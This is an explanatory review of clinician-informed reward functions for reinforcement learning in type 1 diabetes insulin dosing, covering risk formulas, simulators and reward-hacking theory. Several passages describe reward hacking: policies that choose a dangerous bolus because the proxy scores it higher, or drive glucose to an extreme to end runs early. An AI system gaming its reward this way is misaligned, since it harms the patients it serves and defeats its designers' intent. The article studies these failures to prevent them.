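# Clinician-informed reward functions for reinforcement learning in diabetes care, and whether they can be gamed

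## Insulin dosing as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. A reward function scores each decision, and training changes the program's behaviour to make the total score as high as possible. In diabetes care, researchers use the method mainly to decide how much insulin a person should get from one moment to the next. They often make the reward function clinician-informed by writing clinical knowledge into it, for instance that a very low glucose reading is worse than a moderately high one. Training can still maximise such a function in ways that no clinician would accept.

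### Diabetes and insulin

Insulin is a hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood and reduces the liver's glucose production. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin. In type 2, the body makes too little insulin or responds to it too weakly. People with type 1 cannot survive without external insulin, as Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whereas many people with type 2 manage on other drugs. Most research on learned dosing therefore concerns type 1. An estimated 9.5 million people had type 1 in 2025, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review of medical simulation.

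Basal insulin is the slow background supply that keeps glucose steady overnight and between meals. A bolus is a larger dose taken to cover a meal or bring down high glucose. An "artificial pancreas" connects a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor that reports glucose about every five minutes, to an insulin pump and a control algorithm. Most commercial systems automate only the basal part. The user still has to announce meals, and people often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget to enter them, as Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of 69 studies.

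Delay makes the control problem hard. Insulin from a pump must pass from the tissue under the skin into the blood before it begins to act on the liver and muscles, and glucose from a meal may already be rising by then. In the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, systems that took 30 to 45 minutes to detect a meal generally kept low glucose rare, but left people with more high glucose than systems that received meal information in advance. The opposite mistake is to give a second dose because the first has not worked yet, since both doses then act together and neither can be removed.

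Too much insulin and too little cause harm on different timescales. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as hypoglycaemia and glucose above 180 mg/dL as hyperglycaemia. Below 54 mg/dL the brain begins to run short of glucose, and *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) calls for immediate action. One badly timed dose can cause a severe episode within hours, and that episode can progress to seizure, coma or death. High glucose mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, although a near-total lack of insulin is also an emergency. The best evidence on this slow damage in type 1 diabetes comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which compared intensive with standard treatment. A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, averaged about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the standard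 group. Intensive treatment reduced the onset and progression of eye, kidney and nerve disease by 50–76%.

### One five-minute step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) formulates insulin dosing as a reinforcement learning problem in a typical way. Every five minutes, the program chooses an *action*, the amount of insulin to deliver, which can be zero. It bases the choice on the *state*, which consists of the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the state to an action, here a neural network. Strictly speaking, the state is only a partial view of the simulated patient, because the policy receives none of the simulated body's 13 internal variables and no information about meals.

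Suppose that at noon the sensor reads 160 mg/dL and is climbing, and the policy delivers one unit. At 12:05 the sensor reads 168, and the reward function returns a number, the *reward*. The documentation of Xie (2018), *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, includes a simple reward function as sample code. It returns +1 for a reading between 70 and 180, −1 for a reading above that range and −2 for a reading below it, so this step earns +1. The window of readings and doses then moves forward by one place, and the cycle repeats, 288 times a day.

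That +1 carries almost no information about the unit of insulin, which has barely reached the blood. The effect of the dose is spread over dozens of later readings. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards from this step onwards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, which Fox and colleagues set at 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead keeps 89% of its weight, a reward four hours ahead 62%, and a reward a day ahead less than 6%. This horizon is long enough to include the effects of a lunchtime bolus but far too short to include kidney disease. Slow harm can influence the policy only if the reward function penalizes high glucose when it occurs, and someone has to choose the size of that penalty.

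### What differs from person to person

The main argument for learning a dosing policy instead of programming one is that people's insulin needs differ so much. Clinicians describe these needs with a carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and a correction factor, the fall in glucose that one unit causes. Among the 100 virtual adults in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), the carbohydrate ratio ranges from 7.2 to 29.5 grams per unit. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate therefore requires about eight units for one adult and two for another. To account for these differences, Fox and colleagues scaled the maximum dose to each patient's basal rate. They either trained a new policy for each patient or adjusted one trained on another patient in the same age group.

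When the simulated meals came at more predictable times, the policies in that study cut average glucose risk by a further 24% without meal announcements.

Treatment goals also vary from person to person. The American Diabetes Association committee suggests that most adults aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 70% of the time and below 70 less than 4% of the time. For older adults, it relaxes the first figure to 50% and tightens the second to 1%. It also tells clinicians to set goals with the patient. A reward function that suits a healthy thirty-year-old may therefore be wrong for a frail eighty-year-old. Fox and colleagues personalized the doses but applied the same risk formula to all their patients, including children.

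### A score that stands in for health

A chess program can learn from wins and losses, and some medical problems offer a similar signal. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that used rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death. Diabetes has no such endpoint on a useful timescale, since kidney failure may come decades after the doses that contributed to it. A glucose trace also doesn't record fear of hypoglycaemia, which can seriously reduce a person's quality of life.

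Established clinical measures are not adequate reward functions by themselves. A1C is closely linked to complications but does not capture low glucose or swings in glucose. In ACCORD, a large trial in type 2 diabetes, doctors tried to bring one group's A1C close to normal. The intensive treatment lowered A1C, but the organisers stopped it after a median of 3.5 years because more patients in that group were dying. The American Diabetes Association committee lists large early doses of insulin, weight gain and frequent hypoglycaemia among the concerns about the treatment, but cautions that the link between hypoglycaemia and the deaths was not straightforward.

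The *true reward* is the objective that designers and patients really care about, which usually nobody has written down in full. The *proxy reward* is the formula that training actually uses. *Reward hacking*, or gaming the objective, means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly by the true reward. (Theorists have more exact definitions, which compare how two reward functions rank policies.)

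In an invented example, a designer gives one point for every reading in range and nothing for any other reading. With a patient's usual breakfast bolus, glucose stays above 180 mg/dL for two hours and never goes low. That puts 24 of the day's 288 readings out of range, for a score of 264. The algorithm then learns to give a bigger bolus, which keeps glucose high for only half an hour but later leaves it at 45 mg/dL for 45 minutes. Only 15 readings are now out of range, so the dangerous dose scores higher, at 273. The designer switches to the sample rule above, with −1 for high readings and −2 for low ones. The usual bolus now scores 240 and the bigger one 249, so the dangerous dose still scores higher, even though the rule treats a low reading as worse than a high one. For this patient, the usual bolus scores higher only if the penalty per low reading is above 3. Every reward function of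 this kind sets how much low glucose counts relative to high glucose, and the right ratio is a clinical judgement.

Fox and colleagues found a different loophole while designing their own reward. Their formula penalised each glucose reading according to its danger, so no step could score above zero. A simulated run ended when glucose reached an extreme value. They point out that the best way to maximise a sum of penalties is to end the run as soon as possible, which here means driving the patient's glucose to that extreme. They closed the loophole by subtracting 100,000 points whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. The original formula was a published clinical risk measure and was medically reasonable, but combining it with the rule for ending runs created the loophole. More generally, Riachi and colleagues note that domain knowledge is an integral part of reward design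 but does not rule out a mis-specified reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes the same problem across current AI systems, which developers train on stand-ins such as user ratings and software tests.

### Virtual patients

A program that learns by trial and error makes mistakes as it learns. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) observe in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that letting it explore harmful treatments on patients would be unjustifiable outside a formal trial. The amount of experience needed is another obstacle. Fox and colleagues' experiments covered more than 2.1 million hours of simulated life, or about 240 years.

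Nearly all of this work therefore takes place in simulators, especially the UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its equations model how glucose and insulin move through the stomach, gut, liver, blood and other tissues. Each virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in those equations. The 2008 version has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers had reliable data on how the constants vary only for adults without diabetes, so they kept that spread and shifted the averages. That year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical animal trials of certain insulin treatments. By 2014, Dalla Man and colleagues counted 32 academic groups using it.

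Most reinforcement learning researchers use Xie's free Python version, which reproduces the 2008 model with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* chose it because the original requires algorithms to run inside Matlab Simulink, a commercial package. Xie's program also lets users supply their own reward function in a few lines of code. By default, the reward at each step is the amount by which a glucose danger score has fallen since the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the first score minus the last, so the total does not reflect how dangerous glucose levels were in between.

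Papers commonly describe the simulator as FDA-approved. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the agency accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions only for simulating a single meal, and simulations of several meals would not be realistic because the simulated patients' constants never change. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in those versions the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added daily rhythms. The reinforcement learning experiments typically run for days, with several meals a day.

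### A wrong reward, a wrong simulator, a badly trained policy

When a learned policy doses insulin badly, the cause may be the reward function, the simulator or the training, and fixing one will not fix the others.

If the reward is wrong, the policy maximizes it and leaves the patient worse off, as with the oversized breakfast bolus. This is the only one of these failures that counts as reward hacking. A perfect simulator would not prevent it, and better training would only make the policy choose the harmful dose more reliably.

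The reward may rank outcomes exactly as a clinician would, and the policy may serve the virtual patients well, but if the simulator is wrong, real patients will respond differently. *The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real trials of automated insulin delivery than among the virtual patients of the simulator's 2008 version. Dalla Man and colleagues suggest that this happened because, in people with type 1 diabetes, insulin acts more strongly once glucose drops below a certain level, an effect the 2008 equations leave out. They added it in 2013, but Xie's version reproduces the 2008 model. A policy can therefore look safe in Xie's version partly because low glucose is milder and rarer there than in real patients, and improving the reward function would not reveal this.

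Results can also differ between simulators. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a meal-detection method that its developers tested on two simulators. Compared with treatment without automation, time below 70 mg/dL rose by 0.4 percentage points on UVA/Padova and by 2.7 percentage points on the Hovorka model.

A badly trained policy scores poorly even on its own proxy reward. Fox and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning is unstable and often does badly in the worst case. They trained from several random starting points and used separate validation data to choose which policy to keep. Frost and colleagues isolated another cause of poor performance, the way treatment records are prepared for training. They kept the reward and the 30 virtual patients fixed and varied only the records. Some policies learned from the original records, with decisions at irregular times, and others from records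 averaged into regular time blocks, a common practice in hospital research. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Estimates from the averaged records had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

In practice the faults can be hard to separate. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis study in which the reward penalised high organ-failure scores and the learned policy recommended gentler treatment for the sickest patients. Its designers blamed the small number of severe cases in the data. Other researchers pointed out that the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment but still scored badly because they were so ill at the start, which lowered the reward for treating them aggressively. The records also contained no severely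 ill patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the program could not learn that withholding treatment would have been worse.

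## How clinical judgement becomes a formula

In the breakfast example, the size of one penalty decided whether the dangerous dose scored higher. Designers mostly take such numbers from measures that diabetes researchers had already built for judging glucose records. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* (Williams, Rand and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 of these measures. Each contains a judgement about how bad one glucose level is compared with another. Some use a range agreed by a committee or a curve whose constants a researcher chose, and others use a formula that statisticians fitted to clinicians' ratings.

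### Time in range

Time in range is the share of CGM readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes using insulin and glucagon* traces these limits to the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, and expert consensus has since made them standard for CGM records. Clinicians also sort readings outside the range into four bands: very low (below 54), low (54–69), high (181–250) and very high (above 250). A stricter version, time in tight range, lowers the upper limit to 140 mg/dL.

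Clinicians can use the American Diabetes Association committee's consensus goals to judge whether treatment is acceptable, but the goals don't establish whether 80% of time in range with 5% below range is better or worse than 65% in range with 1% below range. A reward function has to rank these outcomes, because training compares every outcome on a single scale. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia for Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, point out that time in range and time below range do not combine into a well-defined cost function for automated optimisation.

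Time in range is a very poor measure of low glucose on its own. In the 225 CGM records that Klonoff and colleagues studied, its correlation with time below 70 mg/dL was 0.01. Participants spent about 36% of their time above the range and under 4% below it, so differences in time in range came almost entirely from high glucose. Clinicians who ranked the same records also took low glucose into account. Their rankings ranged from the 25th to the 62nd percentile, where 100 is the worst, for records with about 70% time in range, and from the 44th to the 97th for records with about 50%.

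### The Kovatchev and Magni risk functions

A glycaemic risk function gives every glucose value its own danger score, so that a fall from 60 to 45 mg/dL makes a difference. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 1997. It corrects for a lopsided scale. As Patek, Breton and colleagues explain, a reading 40 mg/dL below 110 represents a significant risk of hypoglycaemia, while a reading 40 above it would cause no major concern. With g as glucose in mg/dL, the formula is:

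K(g) = 10·(1.509·((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The logarithm stretches the low end of the glucose scale and compresses the high end. The expression inside the square is negative for low glucose, positive for high glucose and zero at about 112.5 mg/dL. Squaring it makes the risk score rise as glucose moves away from that value in either direction. For a reading of 70 mg/dL, ln g is 4.248, and raising that to the power 1.084 gives 4.797. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.584, multiplying by 1.509 gives −0.881, and ten times the square of that is 7.8.

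A reading of 180 also scores 7.7, and readings of 20 and 600 both score 100. The clinical judgement in the formula, set by its constants, is that the two ends of the target range are as bad as each other, and so are two extremes far outside it. Researchers usually report the average score over a record, often split into a Low Blood Glucose Index and a High Blood Glucose Index. Because an average is a sum divided by a count, the same curve can serve as a reward function if the reward for each reading is minus its score.

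Magni and colleagues published a curve of the same shape in 2007, with other constants:

M(g) = 10·(3.5506·((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

Fox and colleagues, who trained their policies on Magni's function, state that its constants give 70 and 280 mg/dL the same score, 25. At 50 mg/dL, Magni's function gives 56.3. Kovatchev's gives 22.5 at 50 mg/dL, 7.8 at 70 and 29.3 at 280. These last four scores are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the papers.

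Kovatchev's score for 280 is thus almost four times its score for 70, whereas Magni's function scores the two equally. A reading of 50 is as bad as one of 250 under Kovatchev's function and one of 400 under Magni's, so 280 is worse than 50 under the first but better under the second. Both functions have a reputation for penalising low glucose more heavily than high glucose, and both do so at equal distances from the middle of the range, but Magni's gives a policy a much stronger incentive to tolerate high glucose in order to avoid a low.

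The choice of function also changes the glucose level that a policy aims for. Magni's function is lowest at about 139 mg/dL and Kovatchev's at 112.5, and a policy that could hold glucose perfectly steady would hold it at that level. These levels correspond to A1Cs of about 6.6% and 6.0%, according to the conversion from average glucose that Williams and colleagues give. Real glucose fluctuates, and because both functions rise faster on the low side, the best average is somewhat above the lowest point of each.

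Both scores depend only on the current reading. This is less of a defect in a reward than in an alarm, because if glucose is at 75 and falling fast, the low readings that follow will bring their own penalties. But if discounting is ignored, a low that lasts an hour at night gets the same total penalty as twelve brief dips spread over two weeks with the same readings.

### A formula that fails when checked by hand

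Fox and colleagues print the Magni function with two errors. The inner bracket is missing, so that 3.7932 comes off after the multiplication instead of before it, and the constant 3.5506 appears as 3.35506:

10·(3.35506·(ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)²

Taken literally, this function gives 553 at 70 mg/dL and 1,087 at 280, instead of 25 at both. At 50 mg/dL it gives 448, so a dangerously low reading scores better than one at the bottom of the target range. Its minimum is near 3 mg/dL, a level no patient would survive. A policy trained on it would score better the lower it drove glucose, until the run ended at 10 mg/dL with the 100,000-point deduction.

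This is almost certainly a printing error. The values that Fox and colleagues state for 70 and 280 match the correct formula, as does their description of the curve, which assigns more risk to low glucose than to high. Their policies also avoided hypoglycaemia, which the printed formula would have encouraged. The constant is also a misprint, because restoring only the bracket gives 22.3 for both readings.

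*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients using deep reinforcement learning* (2022) puts the bracket in the right place but repeats the incorrect constant 3.35506. This error is nearly harmless because it shrinks every penalty by about 11%, and shrinking all rewards in proportion does not change which policy is best. It would, however, slightly change the size of these penalties relative to a fixed deduction, such as the one for ending a run.

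Units cause similar errors. Williams and colleagues' table includes a version of another score, GRADE, for readings in mg/dL that multiplies the reading by 18 instead of dividing, which puts the safest glucose level at about 0.3 mg/dL. Anyone who copies a reward function into code can catch mistakes like these in a few minutes by calculating its value at a low, a normal and a high reading, and finding which glucose level gets the best score. A training run might not expose them, because the learning curve rises just as smoothly when the policy is learning from a faulty reward function.

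### GRADE: clinicians rate single readings

The Glycaemic Risk Assessment Diabetes Equation, or GRADE, takes its numbers from clinicians directly. In 2007, Hill, Hindmarsh and colleagues, in *A method for assessing quality of control from glucose profiles*, asked 50 diabetes professionals to assign a risk value to each of 40 glucose concentrations. They summarised the answers and derived one general function from them. Tura, Farngren and colleagues (2015), in *Four-Point Preprandial Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose for the Assessment of Glycemic Control*, give it as follows, with G as glucose in mmol/L (mg/dL divided by 18):

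GRADE = 425·(log₁₀(log₁₀ G) + 0.16)²

The score for a record is the average over its readings. Hill and colleagues reported 1.1 for people without diabetes and 8.09 for an example record from type 1 diabetes, and regarded scores below 5 as normal. They also split each score by source. In the type 1 example, 72% of the score came from high glucose, 20% from low glucose and 8% from readings in the normal range.

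The table compares the three curves. Tura and colleagues report that GRADE's penalty is lowest at 5.0 mmol/L, after rounding, and equal at 2.8 and 11.9 mmol/L (about 50 and 214 mg/dL). The other values are calculated from the formulas.

| Function | Score at 50 mg/dL | At 70 | At 180 | At 280 | Lowest at | High reading as bad as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 15.8 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 23.7 | 89 | about 215 |
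| Kovatchev | 22.5 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 29.3 | 112.5 | 250 |
| Magni | 56.3 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 139 | 400 |

(Scores are comparable along a row but not down a column, since each function has its own scale.)

GRADE is the only one of these built on a panel's ratings, and it penalises high glucose most heavily. A reading of 180 mg/dL, still inside the consensus target, gets a risk score more than five times that of a reading of 70. Used as a reward function, GRADE would pull glucose towards 89 mg/dL, which leaves little margin if a dose turns out too strong. The professionals rated isolated glucose values and were not asked what level a machine should aim for when its sensor is noisy and its insulin takes effect late.

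### The Glycemia Risk Index: clinicians rank whole records

Klonoff and colleagues gave clinicians a task closer to their daily work, rating 14-day CGM records from 225 adults who used insulin. The records came from four clinical trials and were split about evenly among four groups. Three groups had type 1 diabetes and used a partly automated pump, an ordinary pump or injections, and the fourth had type 2 and used injections. The 330 raters were clinicians from six continents who reported reviewing at least 20 such records a month.

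Pretesting had shown that a clinician could compare five records at a time, so the clinicians ranked five per task, from best to worst. They worked from the records alone, without further instructions. Each record appeared in 22 of these comparisons and received a rank from 0 to 4 in each. The researchers sorted the records by average rank and converted the order to a percentile, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst. A score of 50 places a record in the middle of this collection but does not correspond to a known chance of harm.

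Klonoff and colleagues describe the comparisons as balanced, with every pair of records appearing together in two groups. That cannot be true of the whole collection, because each record appeared in 22 groups of five and so was grouped with at most 88 of the other 224 records. The numbers would fit five separate sets of 45 records, with every pair inside a set grouped together twice. If the researchers did divide the records this way, the percentiles also depend on the sets having been of similar quality.

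Klonoff and colleagues then set out to predict the percentiles from seven standard measures: the shares of time in the five glucose bands, average glucose and a measure of variability. A principal component analysis, which identifies measures that rise and fall together, separated them into one group related to low glucose and another related to high glucose. The researchers dropped time in range because it can be calculated from the other four shares, and average glucose and variability because they largely duplicated the rest.

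They then fitted a linear regression to the four remaining shares. The coefficient for low glucose was about 0.8 of that for very low glucose, and the coefficient for high glucose was about 0.5 of that for very high. With those ratios fixed, a second regression set the weights of the two groups:

GRI = 3.0·(VLow + 0.8·Low) + 1.6·(VHigh + 0.5·High)

Each term is a percentage of time, and any result above 100 counts as 100.

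Two invented records, both with 72% time in range, show the effect. One has 1% very low, 3% low, 4% very high and 20% high, for a GRI of 3.0·(1 + 2.4) + 1.6·(4 + 10) = 32.6. The other has no low readings, 4% very high and 24% high, for a GRI of 1.6·(4 + 12) = 25.6. The first scores seven points worse because it includes almost an hour a day below 70 mg/dL, about 14 minutes of it below 54. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a change of treatment removes most of a patient's lows, and the GRI improves from 90 to 75 even though time in range worsens from 46% to 40%.

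The GRI had a correlation of 0.95 with the clinicians' percentiles and explained 90% of their variation, compared with 82% for time in range alone. A model that combined time in range with time below range explained 89%, so most of the improvement came from counting lows separately and very little from the finer bands. The typical error was still about nine percentile points.

The two panels of clinicians weighted low glucose very differently. The GRI penalises a reading of 65 mg/dL three times as much as one of 200, whereas GRADE penalises the reading of 200 almost four times as much as the one of 65. The difference may be partly due to the task. A professional who sees the number 200 on its own may think of years of damage, whereas a clinician who looks at two weeks of someone's readings already expects many of 200 and notices the lows. A designer therefore cannot look up a single set of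 weights that represents "clinicians' judgement".

### The reward that the GRI implies

Klonoff and colleagues list automated insulin dosing among the uses of their index, as a way of quantifying glucose patterns so that developers can choose which trade-offs to make. They do not give a reward for individual readings, but the formula implies one. If a record has N readings, each very low reading adds 100/N percentage points to VLow and therefore 3.0 × 100/N to the GRI. The other bands work the same way. Leaving out the common factor of 100/N and reversing the sign gives:

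| Reading (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 54 | −3.0 |
| 54–69 | −2.4 |
| 70–180 | 0 |
| 181–250 | −0.8 |
| Above 250 | −1.6 |

A policy that maximises the undiscounted sum of these rewards also minimises the GRI, as long as the score stays below the cap of 100. Discounting makes the match only approximate.

This reward is flat within each band. A reading of 20 mg/dL gets the same penalty as one of 53, although 20 can kill, and 600 gets the same penalty as 251. A deeper low within a band usually adds up to a larger total penalty, but only because it takes longer to recover from. Falling from 70 to 69 lowers the reward by 2.4, and falling from 54 to 53 lowers it by only another 0.6, so most of the penalty for a low applies at the edge of the target range. Inside the range, 71 earns the same reward as 120, so a policy keeps a safety margin only if it has learned from experience that glucose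 near 70 tends to go lower.

Capping the GRI at 100 creates another flat region. A day with eight hours below 54 mg/dL scores 100, and so does a day spent entirely below that level. If a designer used the capped daily score as the reward, a policy would receive the same reward for both days. The rewards in the table avoid this problem because they have no cap.

In the breakfast example, whether the GRI weights favour the usual bolus over the larger, dangerous one depends on how high the high readings are. The usual bolus left 24 readings high, while the larger one left 6 high and 9 at 45 mg/dL. If the high readings are all at or below 250 mg/dL, the penalty is 19.2 for the usual bolus and 31.8 for the larger one. If they are all above 250, the penalties are 38.4 and 36.6, so the dangerous dose scores better. The smooth curves also favour the dangerous dose once the high readings exceed a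 threshold, which is about 190 mg/dL for GRADE, 213 for Kovatchev's function and 317 for Magni's. These thresholds count only out-of-range readings and assume that all the high ones are equal.

Adding up readings also dilutes rare events. Dawnbringer, Hill and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Development of a three-dimensional scoring model*, where they combined Kovatchev's two indices with a measure of variability to find the patients who most urgently needed attention. When they averaged each part over all the days in a period, high glucose dominated and the score failed to capture the danger of the lows. Using only the worst day for hypoglycaemia gave the lows too much weight. They settled on the average of the worst half of the days because it made the score correlate about equally with severe highs and severe lows.

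Five clinicians then judged CGM curves without seeing the scores. In 86.5% of cases, the majority agreed with the model about which curves were most alarming. That supports counting the worst days more heavily. An ordinary sum of rewards does not do this, so a designer who wanted that weighting would have to score whole days or weeks instead of single readings.

### Whether a better score means better health

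The GRI is based on clinicians' rankings, not on what later happened to patients, which Klonoff and colleagues call their most important limitation. Newer studies have compared the score with complications. *Association of Glycaemia Risk Index With Indices of Atherosclerosis* (2025) covered 999 people with diabetes. Eye disease affected 31% of those in the highest third of GRI scores and 16% of those in the lowest third, while kidney disease affected 28% and 13%. But the highest third also had a higher average A1C (7.6% against 6.6%) and had lived with diabetes for longer, and everyone's glucose and complications were measured at about the same time. The comparison therefore cannot show that lowering the GRI prevents complications, or that the GRI adds information beyond A1C.

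Zhao, Heng and colleagues (2025) found in *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness in type 2 diabetes* that people with a higher GRI had thicker artery walls, an early sign of vascular disease. The correlation among their 450 patients was 0.42. Their main estimate deserves less trust, because they report 7.2 as an odds ratio in the abstract but as a regression coefficient in the results table, and the two mean quite different things.

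Neither study provides much evidence about the weights on low glucose, which matter most for preventing a policy from overdosing. Complications that develop over years mainly reflect high glucose, and Zhao and colleagues' patients spent a median of only 1% of their time below range. In groups with so few lows, the GRI measures nearly the same thing as time in range. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* found a correlation of −0.94 between the two in 147 Saudi children with few lows. Children with better GRI scores even tended to spend slightly more time below 70 mg/dL (a correlation of −0.24). Klonoff and colleagues had warned against applying the index to children before anyone had validated it for them.

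*Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults with type 1 diabetes* (2026), an analysis of the GOLD trial, found the GRI more sensitive than time in range to certain effects of treatment. It still advises clinicians to keep using the conventional measures, and notes that time in range and time in hypoglycaemia together often give a relatively good overview. That is reasonable advice for clinicians, who can notice when one of the two numbers has improved at the other's expense, but a learning algorithm receives only the total.

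### Records of ordinary care

The correlation of 0.95 comes from the records of people in four trials who were treating their diabetes with injections, pumps or a commercial automated system, and who were not trying to obtain a good GRI. On average they spent 60% of the time in range and 1.2% below 54 mg/dL. The regression weights summarise how clinicians ranked records of that kind. Training a policy on the GRI would push it towards whatever records the formula scores best, including ones that ordinary treatment rarely produces.

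Suppose that a policy keeps glucose in range for 95% of the day and below 54 mg/dL for the remaining 5%, which is 72 minutes. Its GRI is 15, and would be the same if all 72 minutes were spent at 30 mg/dL. That score is in the best of Klonoff and colleagues' five zones, and is better than the average of 26 for the people in their sample who used an automated system. Yet the policy would fail a basic safety target, the American Diabetes Association committee's limit for most adults of 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL.

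Nobody knows how the 330 clinicians would have ranked such a record. They might well have put it near the bottom, in which case the formula would be wrong about exactly the kind of record an optimiser had learned to produce. Researchers can collect new rankings of a policy's own records, or learn a reward from clinicians' preferences instead of fixing a formula beforehand. The GRI rankings also covered only glucose, so a clinician who saw two identical traces could not tell that one came from steady dosing and the other from large, erratic doses that happened to cancel out.

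## What theory says about rewards that cannot be gamed

Theorists have studied when training can raise a proxy reward without lowering the true one. Their results apply to any reward function, including the GRI, whether an engineer guessed its weights or hundreds of clinicians supplied the data.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if, for some pair of available policies, one policy has the higher expected return on the proxy and the other has the higher expected return on the true reward. Otherwise, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when one has a higher expected return on the true reward.

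Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, so an agent learns nothing from it. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it is as hard to write as the true reward. A useful proxy would fall between these, simpler than the true reward and missing some of its detail, but never reversing its ranking of any two policies.

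Simplifying a reward safely is harder than it looks. Suppose the true reward for a day of insulin dosing subtracts 1 point for each hour above 180 mg/dL, 2 for each hour at 54–69 and 10 for each hour below 54. A designer merges the two low bands and subtracts 3 points for each hour below 70. This penalty seems sensible because most low readings are only slightly low, and it is still three times the penalty for high glucose. The table shows scores for three invented policies.

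| Policy | Hours above 180 | Hours at 54–69 | Hours below 54 | True reward | Merged proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Moderate | 4 | 1 | 0 | −6 | −7 |
| Aggressive | 1 | 0 | 1 | −11 | −4 |

The aggressive policy scores lowest of the three on the true reward and highest on the proxy. If only the cautious and moderate policies were available, merging the bands would do no harm, because the moderate policy scores higher than the cautious one on both rewards.

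A much cruder proxy works better here. If it only subtracts 1 point for each hour below 54 mg/dL, the cautious and moderate policies tie at 0 and the aggressive one scores −1. The proxy no longer distinguishes the first two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable for these three. It becomes hackable if we add a fourth policy that gives almost no insulin and leaves glucose high for 20 hours, because that policy scores 0 and beats the aggressive one despite having a lower true reward, −20.

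### Why the condition is so demanding

A policy's *visit counts* are how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Its expected return is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that state and action. Two reward functions therefore differ only in the rates at which one kind of visit can replace another without changing the expected return.

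Suppose the true reward penalizes an hour of low glucose as much as five hours of high glucose, while the proxy penalizes it as much as three. A change in dosing that adds one hour low and removes four hours high then raises the proxy by one point and lowers the true reward by one point. The proxy also rises while the true reward falls if the change removes any other amount between three and five hours high for each hour low it adds. The two rewards are unhackable only if no available change in dosing trades low glucose for high at a rate within that range.

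If a policy can vary the probability of every dose in every state, its visit counts can shift slightly in every direction, including any that raise one reward while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set of policies with this freedom, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The result still holds when the set includes only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that nearly always choose the same dose in the same state, because both sets allow small shifts in every direction.

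Time in range is a flat step because it rewards every glucose reading within the range equally. Skalse and colleagues show that such a reward is hackable when the true reward is a smooth hump, even though the step looks like a simplified version of the hump. A day spent entirely at 175 mg/dL is 100% in range, while a day split evenly between 120 and 185 is only 50% in range. But Kovatchev's function gives the steady day a risk of 6.8 and the split day an average of 4.4. If that function defined the true reward, a policy could raise time in range while increasing the patient's risk.

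The result changes when the number of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, a condition the original proof overlooked. Two policies never meet this condition, and a proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

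The theorem is little help to a clinician. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the GRI or Magni's function is one, and checking would require knowing how the true reward ranks the policies. A hospital choosing among a dozen fixed protocols could ask its clinicians to rank them instead of relying on a proxy.

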